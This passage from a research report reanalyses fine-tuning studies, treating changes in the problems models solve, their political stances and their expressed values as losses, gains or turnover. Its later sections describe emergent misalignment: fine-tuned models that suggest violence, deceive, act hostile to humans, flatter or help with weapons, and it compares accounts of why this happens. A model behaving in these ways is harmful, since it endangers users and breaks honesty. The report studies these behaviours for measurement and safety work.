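Recovery tests can show that a behavior was suppressed, but they can't prove that it was erased, since another prompt or a different kind of retraining might still bring it back. If a model has lost five behaviors, a tester might report that two returned under different prompts, one returned much faster during retraining than in a control, and two did not return in any test. All five still count as losses in the gap calculation, because the gap describes what the model does on the fixed test. But a developer who wanted those behaviors gone should treat the three that returned as still present.

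## Losses and gains in the problems a model can solve

Math and programming problems avoid most of the difficulties of listing behaviors. Each problem is a separate item, and a program can check the answer. Only solving a problem would be listed as a behavior, so a change from solved to unsolved is always a loss. The tester still has to decide how many attempts to allow, and that choice can reverse the result.

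Researchers have collected this kind of data because of a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this form of fine-tuning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. This method usually raises accuracy on the first attempt. The dispute is over whether the trained model can solve new problems or has only become more reliable at those it could already solve with enough attempts.

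### Preserved, lost and gained problems

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared eight fine-tuned models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to the versions they started from. Both versions attempted every problem many times, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the check. Most models made 8,192 attempts at each math problem and 2,048 at each problem in science, coding, logic or factual recall. The 14-billion-parameter models made half as many, and OLMo-2-1B, which was tested only on math, made 256.

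Each problem is then preserved (both versions solve it), lost (only the start model does), gained (only the tuned model does) or never solved. The retention rate is the fraction of problems solved by the start model that the tuned model also solves. The discovery rate is the fraction of problems solved by the tuned model that the start model does not solve.

In the six comparisons of language models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, retention was between 0.93 and 0.99 and discovery was at most 0.02. For OLMo-2-1B, retention was 0.88 and discovery was 0.10. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight models, even though first-attempt accuracy improved. For instance, ProRL-1.5B's average first-attempt accuracy across five math tests rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

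The table shows Baselga's partition of some of these counts. The last three columns were calculated for this report and are not results from Wu and colleagues.

| Model and tests | Preserved | Lost | Gained | Dissimilarity | Turnover | Turnover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2, all tests | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 44% |
| AceReason-7B, all tests | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 67% |
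| OLMo-2-1B, math | 761 | 104 | 83 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 90% |
| AceReason-7B, one LiveBench test | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |

OLMo-2-1B solves 21 fewer problems after training, a net change of 2%, but 187 problems switched between solved and unsolved. On LiveBench's typo-correction test, AceReason-7B solves 12 of 50 problems before training and 12 after, but two of the 12 are different problems.

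Wu and colleagues don't mention ecology, but two of their measures match ecological ones. When losses outnumber gains, their discovery rate equals Baselga's turnover. Their net change rate, (gained − lost) / (preserved + gained + lost), is Podani and Schmera's richness difference with its sign kept, which is an improvement because the sign shows whether the model solves more or fewer problems than before.

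The partition adds little to the counts of losses and gains here. When a model still solves most of the problems it solved before, turnover's share is roughly twice the smaller count divided by the sum of both. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, this gives 96/223, or 43%, close to the exact 44%. The share also depends on which tests are included. It is 26% for math and 53% for all the other tests.

The Sørensen formula also leaves out problems that neither version solves. That makes sense for an open-ended list of behaviors, but the number of test problems is fixed, and a model can only gain problems it hasn't already solved. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 of the 2,563 problems its start model solved, or 6.8%, and gained 48 of the 841 that remained, or 5.7%. OLMo-2-1B lost 12.0% and gained 12.2%. Losses therefore outnumber gains partly because the start models had more solved problems to lose than unsolved problems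 to gain. Both models still solve fewer problems than before, but the difference in counts exaggerates how much more readily training removes a solution than adds one.

Some of the changes may also be sampling noise, since Wu and colleagues don't report retesting an unchanged model. Noise is a particular concern for OLMo-2-1B, which was tested with 256 attempts per problem. If the model hadn't changed, each problem would have at most a 25% chance of being unsolved in one test and solved in the next, so 83 false gains would require at least about 330 borderline problems out of 1,547. Noise probably explains some, but not all, of the gains.

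### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on puzzles from the Reasoning Gym collection. For two of these puzzles, one about counting legs and one about dice, the table shows the share of questions each version solved at least once.

| Attempts per question | Legs: start model | Legs: tuned model | Dice: start model | Dice: tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
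| 1 | 4% | 28% | 0% | 18% |
| 32 | 24% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| 128 | 30% | 30% | 32% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 30% | 48% | 100% |
| 8,192 | not shown | not shown | 100% | 100% |

On leg counting, fine-tuning looks like a clear gain when the model gets one attempt at each question and a clear loss when it gets 1,024. At 128 attempts, the model scores the same before and after fine-tuning, although it may have solved different questions. On dice, 90% of the questions count as gained with 32 attempts, and none do with 8,192.

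Some problems that a model appears to gain through fine-tuning are ones the start model can solve with more attempts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested an image generator before and after tuning on 398 prompts, with up to 128 attempts at each. Both versions succeeded on 362 prompts, only the tuned model on 20, and only the start model on 3. With 1,024 attempts, the start model also succeeded on 10 of the 20. The results also depended on the rules for judging the images. After three people agreed on how to settle disputed colors and counts, only the tuned model succeeded on 20 prompts and only the start model on 5.

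More attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck, so a larger number is not always better. Answers to problems from AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly would have a better than 99.9% chance of hitting the right one within 8,192 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances of a lucky hit. Wu and colleagues found that final answers became less varied after fine-tuning in every comparison they made. For ProRL, the Shannon index of the answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The start model may therefore never have known how to solve some of the lost problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only the final answer can let wrong reasoning through, and that even rare errors of this kind matter when a model gets many attempts.

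Selecting problems by their results causes a further bias. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that one modified model solved within 16 attempts and two other models did not. The modified model's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those attempts, but 3.6% with 256 attempts. Testers should therefore retest lost and gained problems with new attempts before drawing conclusions.

### Losses without gains

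Zhou and Li (2026) did such a retest in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. At several points in training, the model made 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems. Between steps 50 and 275, first-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but the model still solved 58 problems, lost 33 and gained none. The dissimilarity is 33/149, or 0.221, and all of it is nestedness (calculated here).

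In the retest, the later model made up to 2,048 attempts at each of the 33 lost problems and solved none. It solved all 33 comparison problems from the preserved group within 64 attempts. With zero successes in 2,048 attempts, the model's success rate on any one lost problem is probably below 0.15%, so bad luck in the first test can't explain the losses.

The model's ability to solve at least some of the lost problems was suppressed rather than forgotten. In the main test, the checker could not extract an answer from any of the model's responses to these problems, so part of the loss may be a formatting failure. Zhou and Li also restarted the model from points in its own failed attempts where it could try again. Without a hint, 11.7% of the continuations reached a valid answer, compared with 22.7% when Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a workable solution.

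Gains can also come from better formatting or from finishing answers more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that a tenth to a third of the improvement came on problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished. When allowed longer answers, the starting model solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the tuned model got right.

The result on Countdown also depends on which version is used as the start model. With 256 attempts, the model solved about 23% of the problems before any of this training, 60% at step 50 and 39% at step 275. Zhou and Li start from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the model's outputs had a valid format before this training. That choice is reasonable for measuring what later training removed, but the training as a whole produced a net gain in problems solved.

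The number of losses also depends on whether problems or solutions are counted. A problem is preserved if the model can still solve it in at least one way, but most Countdown problems have several solutions. On the 58 preserved problems, the share of possible solutions that the model found fell from 56% to 29%, so counting solutions would show many more losses.

Wu and colleagues followed a different model through training and saw losses increasingly exceed gains on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. At step 30, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Turnover's share of the dissimilarity fell from 75% to 16% (calculated here), so an early test would have suggested replacement, while a later one would have suggested mostly loss.

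In theory, rewarding correct answers need not cause any losses. Wu and colleagues prove that if training adjusted the answers to each problem separately and raised the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, the chance of solving the problem within a given number of attempts could not fall. Real training does not meet these conditions, because it works from a limited sample of attempts and changes parameters that all problems share.

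Zhou and Li offer a more specific explanation. In a simplified model of the training, the push toward an opening move equals how often the model already uses it multiplied by how far its success rate exceeds the average. An opening that works less often than average becomes rarer, even if it is the only way to reach some solutions. Once it is rare, the model has few chances to be rewarded for using it. This fits their finding that training changed the probabilities of opening moves far more than those of the arithmetic that follows.

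Nestedness can also come from gains. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a training method called MaxRL and tests it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 4,096 attempts at each. The MaxRL model solved every problem that its start model solved, plus three that neither the start model nor a conventionally trained version solved. This would count as pure nestedness under the partition, as the losses on Countdown do.

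### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same set of math problems. One copy learned from worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and the other from rewards for its own attempts (reinforcement learning). Each copy then made 256 attempts at every problem in six tests. The table adds up the published counts for the five tests other than AIME 2024. The totals and the last three columns were calculated for this report.

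| Method | Preserved | Lost | Gained | Dissimilarity | Turnover | Nestedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,191 | 46 | 97 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,127 | 110 | 45 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.026 |

Turnover is almost the same for both methods and nestedness is similar, but supervised fine-tuning had a net gain of 51 problems and reinforcement learning had a net loss of 65. The partition into turnover and nestedness therefore hides the most important difference between the methods. Legendre's split shows this difference, with losses of 0.018 and gains of 0.038 for supervised fine-tuning, compared with losses of 0.046 and gains of 0.019 for reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the supervised model gained four problems and lost four, while the reinforcement learning model solved one more problem than the starting model.

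Reinforcement learning did better with few attempts. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, it solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt, against 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, supervised fine-tuning solved more, 66.9% against 55.2%. A user who needs one good answer would probably prefer the model trained with reinforcement learning, even though it lost the ability to solve more problems.

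One plausible reason for the difference is that worked solutions can contain methods the start model would rarely try, while reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes. Zhou and Li's results fit this explanation. A model fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions found 47% of the possible solutions when trained with one example solution per problem, and 77% when trained with eight. But both studies compare whole training recipes on small models, so they don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

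### Multiple-choice questions and guessing

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, each from before and after a stage of training, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because a model that doesn't know an answer can still guess it correctly. If a model guesses at random between two options and takes the same test twice, it will appear to lose 25% of the questions and gain another 25%.

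Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the changes they expect from guessing. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. There is then one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong answers, so

false losses = (error rate before) / (*k* − 1) × (error rate after).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, the formula for false losses gives 0.20/3 × 0.30, or 2% of the questions. Subtracting this would reduce a measured loss of 10% to 8%, although the paper's text gives about 6%. The formula for false gains gives the same 2%, so the correction normally does not affect the net change.

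The correction appears too small even under its own assumptions. Suppose a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and picks at random from four options on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 70%. If the same model takes the test again, it will miss three quarters of the 10% it first got right by chance, so 7.5% of the questions look lost. The formula subtracts only 3 percentage points, because it uses the error rate on all questions (30%) instead of the error rate on the randomly answered ones (75%). That leaves 4.5% of the questions falsely counted as lost and another 4.5% falsely counted as gained.

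The error may be smaller in practice, because real models probably repeat many of their guesses. Harmon and colleagues suspect that INTELLECT-2's last stage of training barely changed the model, and its corrected losses were only 1.3% and its gains 1.4%.

The table shows their corrected totals for five 7-billion-parameter models. The last two columns are approximations calculated here from the published estimates of each model's true knowledge before and after fine-tuning.

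| Stage of training | Tuned model | Lost | Gained | Dissimilarity | Turnover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0.12 | 92% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% | 0.16 | 88% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7% | 14.3% | 0.21 | 81% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 0.13 | 93% |
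| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, more data | OpenThinker | 12.6% | 7.7% | 0.17 | 81% |

Turnover accounts for most of the change at every stage, but its share is probably overestimated because any remaining false losses and false gains are about equally common.

Some of the replacement appears to be real, because it differs by subject. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 16.5% of the questions in a category called culture, which covers sports and film recommendations, and gained only 5.2%. In math, it lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%. The overall figures combine these opposite changes.

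Here too, a model can start getting a question wrong without having lost the knowledge needed to answer it. Some models trained on code often put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. Harmon and colleagues also caution that many of the gains probably come from models following instructions better, which makes the knowledge they already had easier to draw out.

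### From solved problems to values

A shrinking gap is unambiguous for solved problems because their natural reference is the answer key, which contains every problem. Any model's list of solved problems is a subset of the key, so turnover is always zero, every loss widens the gap and every gain narrows it. ProRL-1.5B-v2's gap to the answer key rose from 0.141 to 0.166 because it solved fewer problems in total. A reference model for values, however, holds some stances and lacks others, so a tuned model can move closer to it by losing a stance the reference lacks.

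One correct answer in 8,192 attempts can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but this rule doesn't transfer well to values either. If a model opposes immigration in just one of 8,192 answers, that doesn't show that it holds that view. With enough attempts, most models would probably express most stances at least once, and their profiles would look nearly identical. How often a model expresses each stance is more informative, except for conduct so harmful that even one case matters.

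Stances also lack the obvious default that solved problems have. When a model goes from supporting immigration to being neutral, the change is a loss if the list treats neutrality as the default. Going from support to opposition is both a loss and a gain, although the model has changed its answer to only one question.

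## Value drift as replacement, loss or gain

To count the values a model has lost, we first need to define what it means for a model to have a value. The range of a model's values is the set that ever appears in its answers. Its stance is its position on a particular question, and its firmness is how reliably it gives that position when asked again. These can change separately. If nine out of ten of a model's answers are against the death penalty, its usual stance is the same as if six out of ten were, but firmer.

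Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has adopted a new stance or become less firm in its old one. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each, in which the assistant names a favorite sports team. One copy learned to favor teams from the American South, and the other learned to favor teams from coastal states. Terry then asked nine political questions, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both copies spread their probability more widely, and on support for gay marriage they occasionally answered 1, while the original almost always answered 9.

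Terry had expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead the two ended up similar, with no clear lean either way, so the choice of teams explains little. The copies may have acquired the behavior of expressing opinions, since every training example was an opinionated answer and the original model usually denied having opinions. Or they may have lost consistency, so that the new answers are mostly noise. When Terry asked for explanations, the southern copy sometimes defended its 1 for gay marriage and sometimes replied that it should have been a 9. In both cases, a list of every rating a copy gave would seem to show newly acquired stances, which is a good reason to report the most common answer and the spread separately.

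### How stances change during training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances through both stages of fine-tuning. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and tested them on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the shares of support, opposition and neutrality for each topic. The labels seem reliable, since a manual check of 100 answers found 92% agreement with GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for 93% of 25,000 answers.

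Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although neither dataset was designed to teach political views.

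Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training. PPO uses a separate model to score answers and penalizes large departures from the starting model. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and SimPO is a simpler variant that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. The researchers found little or no value drift with two ordinary datasets, which they attribute to the preferred and rejected answers differing mostly in style rather than stance.

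The figures don't quite support "little or no." They cover three topics for each of three methods on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets. In six of these nine cases, no share moved by more than 0.13, but PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27.

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues widened the difference between the answers in each pair. They had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat changed on immigration.

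| Method | Preferred answers | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supportive | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Opposing | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| DPO | Supportive | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| DPO | Opposing | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | Supportive | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| SimPO | Opposing | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Preference training, at least with DPO, can therefore change stances a great deal if the data contrast them. Oddly, when the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model trained with SimPO mostly became more neutral.

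Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favors but only partly shifts the model toward one it doesn't. Their full results for this model don't fit that conclusion well, because the shift toward opposition was larger than the shift toward support on 6 of the 11 topics. On abortion, the shift was 0.90 toward opposition and 0.84 toward support, and on the death penalty it was 0.81 and 0.30. The model may have started with so much support on some topics that there was little room for more, but that wouldn't make a 0.90 shift toward opposition partial.

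They also conclude that PPO largely preserves earlier stances, but this may depend on the starting point. In the published figures for models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raises opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. However, the published shifts are the same size for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models on every topic and with every method, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

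### Why shares of stances always balance

Each row of the table adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because the three shares always add up to 1. Any loss of one stance must come with an equal gain in the others, so the partition into turnover and nestedness is uninformative.

Suppose the shares of support, neutrality and opposition move from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In the version of the partition for quantities, *A* is the sum of the smaller shares, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The decreases, *B*, and the increases, *C*, are both 0.4. So

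total dissimilarity = 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.4

balanced part = 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4

one-sided part = 0.

If two sets of shares both add up to 1, then *B* and *C* both equal 1 − *A*, so the one-sided part is always zero, whether the model has dropped a habit of refusing, adopted a political cause or become erratic. For DPO on abortion, the total dissimilarity is 0.86 after training toward support and 0.90 after training toward opposition (calculated here from the published shifts), and both changes count as pure replacement.

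Leaving neutrality off the list reverses the result, even though the model's answers are the same. Support and opposition then move from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1), so *A* = 0.3, *B* = 0 and *C* = 0.4. The total dissimilarity is still 0.4, but all of it is now one-sided.

When Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Users may be glad if a model stops refusing to discuss immigration, but a model that stops presenting both sides has lost something worth keeping. Neutrality could reasonably be treated as the default, since a neutral model expresses neither of the other stances, but a list of stances that leaves it out would miss this loss. Recording refusals and balanced answers separately would show which of them declined, although the shares would still add up to a fixed total.

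The shares also don't separate a model's stance from how firmly it holds that stance. A support share of 0.6 could come from a model that always supports immigration on 30 of the 50 questions and never on the other 20. It could also come from a model that supports it in three out of five answers to every question, or from answers so vague that GPT-4o couldn't classify them confidently. With five answers per question, a tester could distinguish these cases by reporting how much the answers to each question vary.

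### From neutral answers to definite ones

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, found that harmful fine-tuning can also move a model from neutral answers to definite stances. They tracked the change with "order parameters", a term from physics for quantities that show which phase a material is in. Here, each order parameter is a plain-English description of one aspect of the answers, and another language model scores the answers against it as training proceeds. The move away from neutrality is all replacement if neutral answers are counted as one share of the total, but all gain if neutrality is treated as the default and only definite stances count as behaviors.

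Training copies of a model on opposite views helps show whether it has dropped its restraint or adopted a particular view. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers. One copy learned from right-leaning answers and another from left-leaning ones. The first moved right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the second moved left. A loss of restraint alone would not move the two copies in opposite directions, so each must have learned something from the slant of its data. A third copy, trained on balanced answers, also ended up to the right of the original model, so the slant doesn't explain the whole change.

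Other results look more like lost restraint. Graham and colleagues wrote prompts to draw out hard-right or hard-left views and had a judge score the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-trained model became more extreme on both sets by about the same amount. One explanation is that it had become easier to push in any direction. But the score measures only how extreme an answer is, so a hard-right reply to a hard-left prompt might also have raised it.

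The right-trained model gave extreme answers 28% of the time when asked eight open questions that did not lead it either way, such as what it thinks of a particular group. The original model gave no extreme answers, so they count as an acquired behavior under these test conditions.

The original model may already have had the associations behind these answers, though. When Graham and colleagues put five training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, its answers shifted in the same direction but much less.

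### More extreme, but less firm

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model giving more extreme answers held its views less firmly. They compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code as a control. Each version played 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and rated 30 items from a moral judgment questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. It rated every item ten times per character, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

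For GPT-4o, ratings of 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. They also rose to 48% after the secure-code control, so more than half of the increase also appeared after fine-tuning on harmless data. On a second questionnaire, about personality, extreme ratings rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after insecure code but fell slightly, to 27.1%, after secure code. The personality questionnaire therefore gives stronger evidence of an effect specific to insecure code.

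Costa and Vicente measured firmness by how much the ten ratings of the same item varied within one role. Their robustness score, the inverse of the average standard deviation, fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training, meaning the ratings varied about four times as much. After the secure-code control it fell by 60%, meaning they varied about two and a half times as much. Roughly half of the added variation therefore also occurred with ordinary fine-tuning.

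The size of the swings differed more. For GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item after insecure-code training, compared with 2 after the control and none before fine-tuning. A character such as the tour guide could strongly agree with an item in one run and strongly disagree with it in another.

General incompetence is an unlikely explanation. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o gave 300 correct answers out of 300 when asked to look up a number in a short table.

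This loss of nuance isn't necessarily a loss of behaviors. GPT-4o still chose a moderate rating 27% of the time, so moderate answers had become rarer but had not disappeared. The shares of the six ratings also add up to 1, so the change would count as pure replacement under the partition. The characters' answers became more varied too, with the variation between their average ratings rising by 70% across the four models. The questionnaires therefore show more extreme stances and less firmness, but they don't establish that the models could no longer express a moderate view.

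Costa and Vicente also looked for a deeper loss inside one of the Qwen models. They gave it 1,000 descriptions of characters and measured how many independent directions its internal activity varied in. After insecure-code training, this number was 10.5% lower at the last layer than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only about half a percentage point.

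This could mean the model has fewer ways to distinguish one character from another. But the evidence comes from a single training run per dataset, and no experiment has shown that the internal change causes the extreme ratings. A more direct test would be to try to recover the moderate answers by using a different scale or a fuller description of the character. If they came back, that would show they had been suppressed rather than lost.

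Average ratings from the same questionnaire, which have no fixed total, show a different pattern. Costa and Vicente also asked the models to answer as themselves and averaged their ratings for each of five moral concerns. The original models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. After insecure-code training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all five highly. Under the quantity version of the partition, this change would count mainly as a one-sided increase. The increase might reflect new moral concerns, or only a tendency to rate everything highly.

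### Catalogs in which values can appear and vanish

The partition should work better on a list where expressing one value doesn't rule out expressing another. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) provide such a list in *Values in the Wild*. They had Claude models label the values expressed in 308,210 real conversations with Claude and found 3,307 distinct values, such as "clarity" and "filial piety", with an average of four per conversation.

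Their figures allow a small test of the partition, although they compare two separate models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. The table covers the six values that were among the ten most common for both models. The last column and the totals were calculated for this report.

| Value | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 24.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
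| Professionalism | 22.8% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Transparency | 18.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Thoroughness | 14.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| Total | 102.1% | 60.4% | 57.0% |

The totals differ, so gains in some values need not equal losses in others. Most of the total dissimilarity (0.242 of 0.298) is one-sided, because Sonnet expressed five of the six values more often. The remaining 0.056 is balanced.

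Comparing the two top-ten lists instead would again hide any net loss or gain of values, because two lists of ten always have the same length. Each list has four values that the other lacks, which gives a dissimilarity of 0.4, all of it turnover.

Even the one-sided result is weak evidence about the models themselves, because their users asked for different things. In conversations about software development, helpfulness appeared more often with Opus (17.5%) than in a sample made up mostly of Sonnet conversations (9.0%), the reverse of the overall order. A comparison before and after fine-tuning should give both versions the same prompts.

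The range of values is also hard to measure. Three quarters of the 3,307 values occurred less than 0.04% of the time. A value with a rate of 0.04% has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations, so most apparent losses and gains among rare values would be due to chance in sampling. Near-synonyms such as "technical excellence" and "technical competence" can also make a change in wording look like a change in values.

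Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) deals with some of these difficulties. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, had Claude mark each one as present or absent in 309,815 conversations with three newer models, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. This method is close to what is needed to profile lost and acquired values.

They then reduced the 339 values to four scales, which together capture 15% of the variation. One scale runs from deference to caution. Opus 4.6 sits 0.09 standard deviations toward deference, and its successor, Opus 4.7, sits 0.24 toward caution. But a model can move toward caution by warning about risks more often or by accommodating users less often, and its position on the scale doesn't show which behavior changed. The original 339 labels could show this, because both kinds of value can appear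 in the same conversation.

Opus 4.7 also leans more toward explaining things in depth than the other model does. If its answers are longer, they have room to express more values, which could look like a gain without a loss. A tester should therefore also compare answers of similar length.

Values that persist, vanish or appear can be counted without the partition. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) does this for ten broad values as a model moves from reasoning about a situation to writing dialogue for it. It counts "survival" when a value in the reasoning also appears in the dialogue, "suppression" when it doesn't, and "emergence" when the dialogue introduces a value the reasoning lacked. The same three counts would work for comparing a start model with a tuned model on the same prompts, and they keep the direction of change that turnover and nestedness discard.

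A catalog can still miss a change in priorities. If fine-tuning led a model to switch from putting kindness before honesty to putting honesty first, both values could appear in its everyday conversations as often as before. In 2025, Anthropic gave twelve models scenarios in which it was hard to satisfy two of the 3,307 values at once.

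## Emergent misalignment as loss or acquisition

A model fine-tuned on insecure code may start suggesting violence to people who ask how to make money. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has lost something that used to prevent these answers or acquired something that produces them.

The disagreement stems from how developers build a chat model. They first train a base model to continue text of every kind, including toxic posts and the speech of fictional villains. Instruction training then turns it into an instruct model, an assistant that answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous requests. The instruct model is usually the start model in experiments on emergent misalignment.

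### Two accounts of the same behavior

According to the erosion account, harmful fine-tuning undoes part of the instruction training, and the base model's old tendencies return. Giordani (2025) defends this view in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. According to the persona account, fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model learned to imitate from its original training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that this happens because such a character would write insecure code or give bad advice, so strengthening it makes the training examples more probable. Because the character is malicious about everything, the model's answers on other subjects change too.

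On both accounts, the model already had what it needed to misbehave before the harmful fine-tuning. The accounts differ on whether the fine-tuning weakened a restraint or strengthened a character.

Behavior alone may not show whether emergent misalignment is a loss or an acquisition. Suppose the start model never suggests violence and the tuned model does. A behavioral profile records one acquired behavior. On the erosion account, the model could always have made the suggestion, but instruction training held it back until fine-tuning weakened the restraint, so the acquired behavior comes from the loss of a mechanism. On the persona account, the restraint may be as strong as before, but fine-tuning has strengthened a character that overrides it. A lost refusal is just as ambiguous, because a model might stop refusing when its restraint weakens or when it takes on a character who wouldn't refuse.

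Other experiments can help distinguish loss from acquisition. If eroding the instruction training is enough to cause misbehavior, harmless fine-tuning that erodes it equally should cause misbehavior too. Fine-tuning should also change a model less if it never had safety training, since it has less restraint to lose. Researchers can also restore the restraint or remove the acquired character inside a model and see which affects the misbehavior.

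### Eight misbehaviors

The most detailed behavioral evidence comes from EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as incorrect legal advice, which produced 104 tuned models. They trained another 104 on harmless data, nearly always good answers to the same prompts.

The test has 3,202 items on eight misbehaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy. The researchers left out items on the subject of a model's own training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice isn't emergent. They scored each change as a fraction of the room for getting worse:

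shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, Gemma-3-12B was deceptive in 40.1% of its scored answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose by an average of 35.3 points out of a possible 59.9, a shift of 0.59.

The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after harmless training, so harmless training did not generally cause misbehavior. The one clear exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code, which had a shift of 0.275. Secure code was the only harmless dataset that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. These results count against the idea that any further training weakens alignment, but harmful data could still weaken it.

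Emergent misalignment studies usually ask eight open-ended questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of harmful fine-tunes with equal scores on this test, apparently meaning within 0.05 of each other. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight misbehaviors. The largest difference within each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers resampled the test items for a single model.

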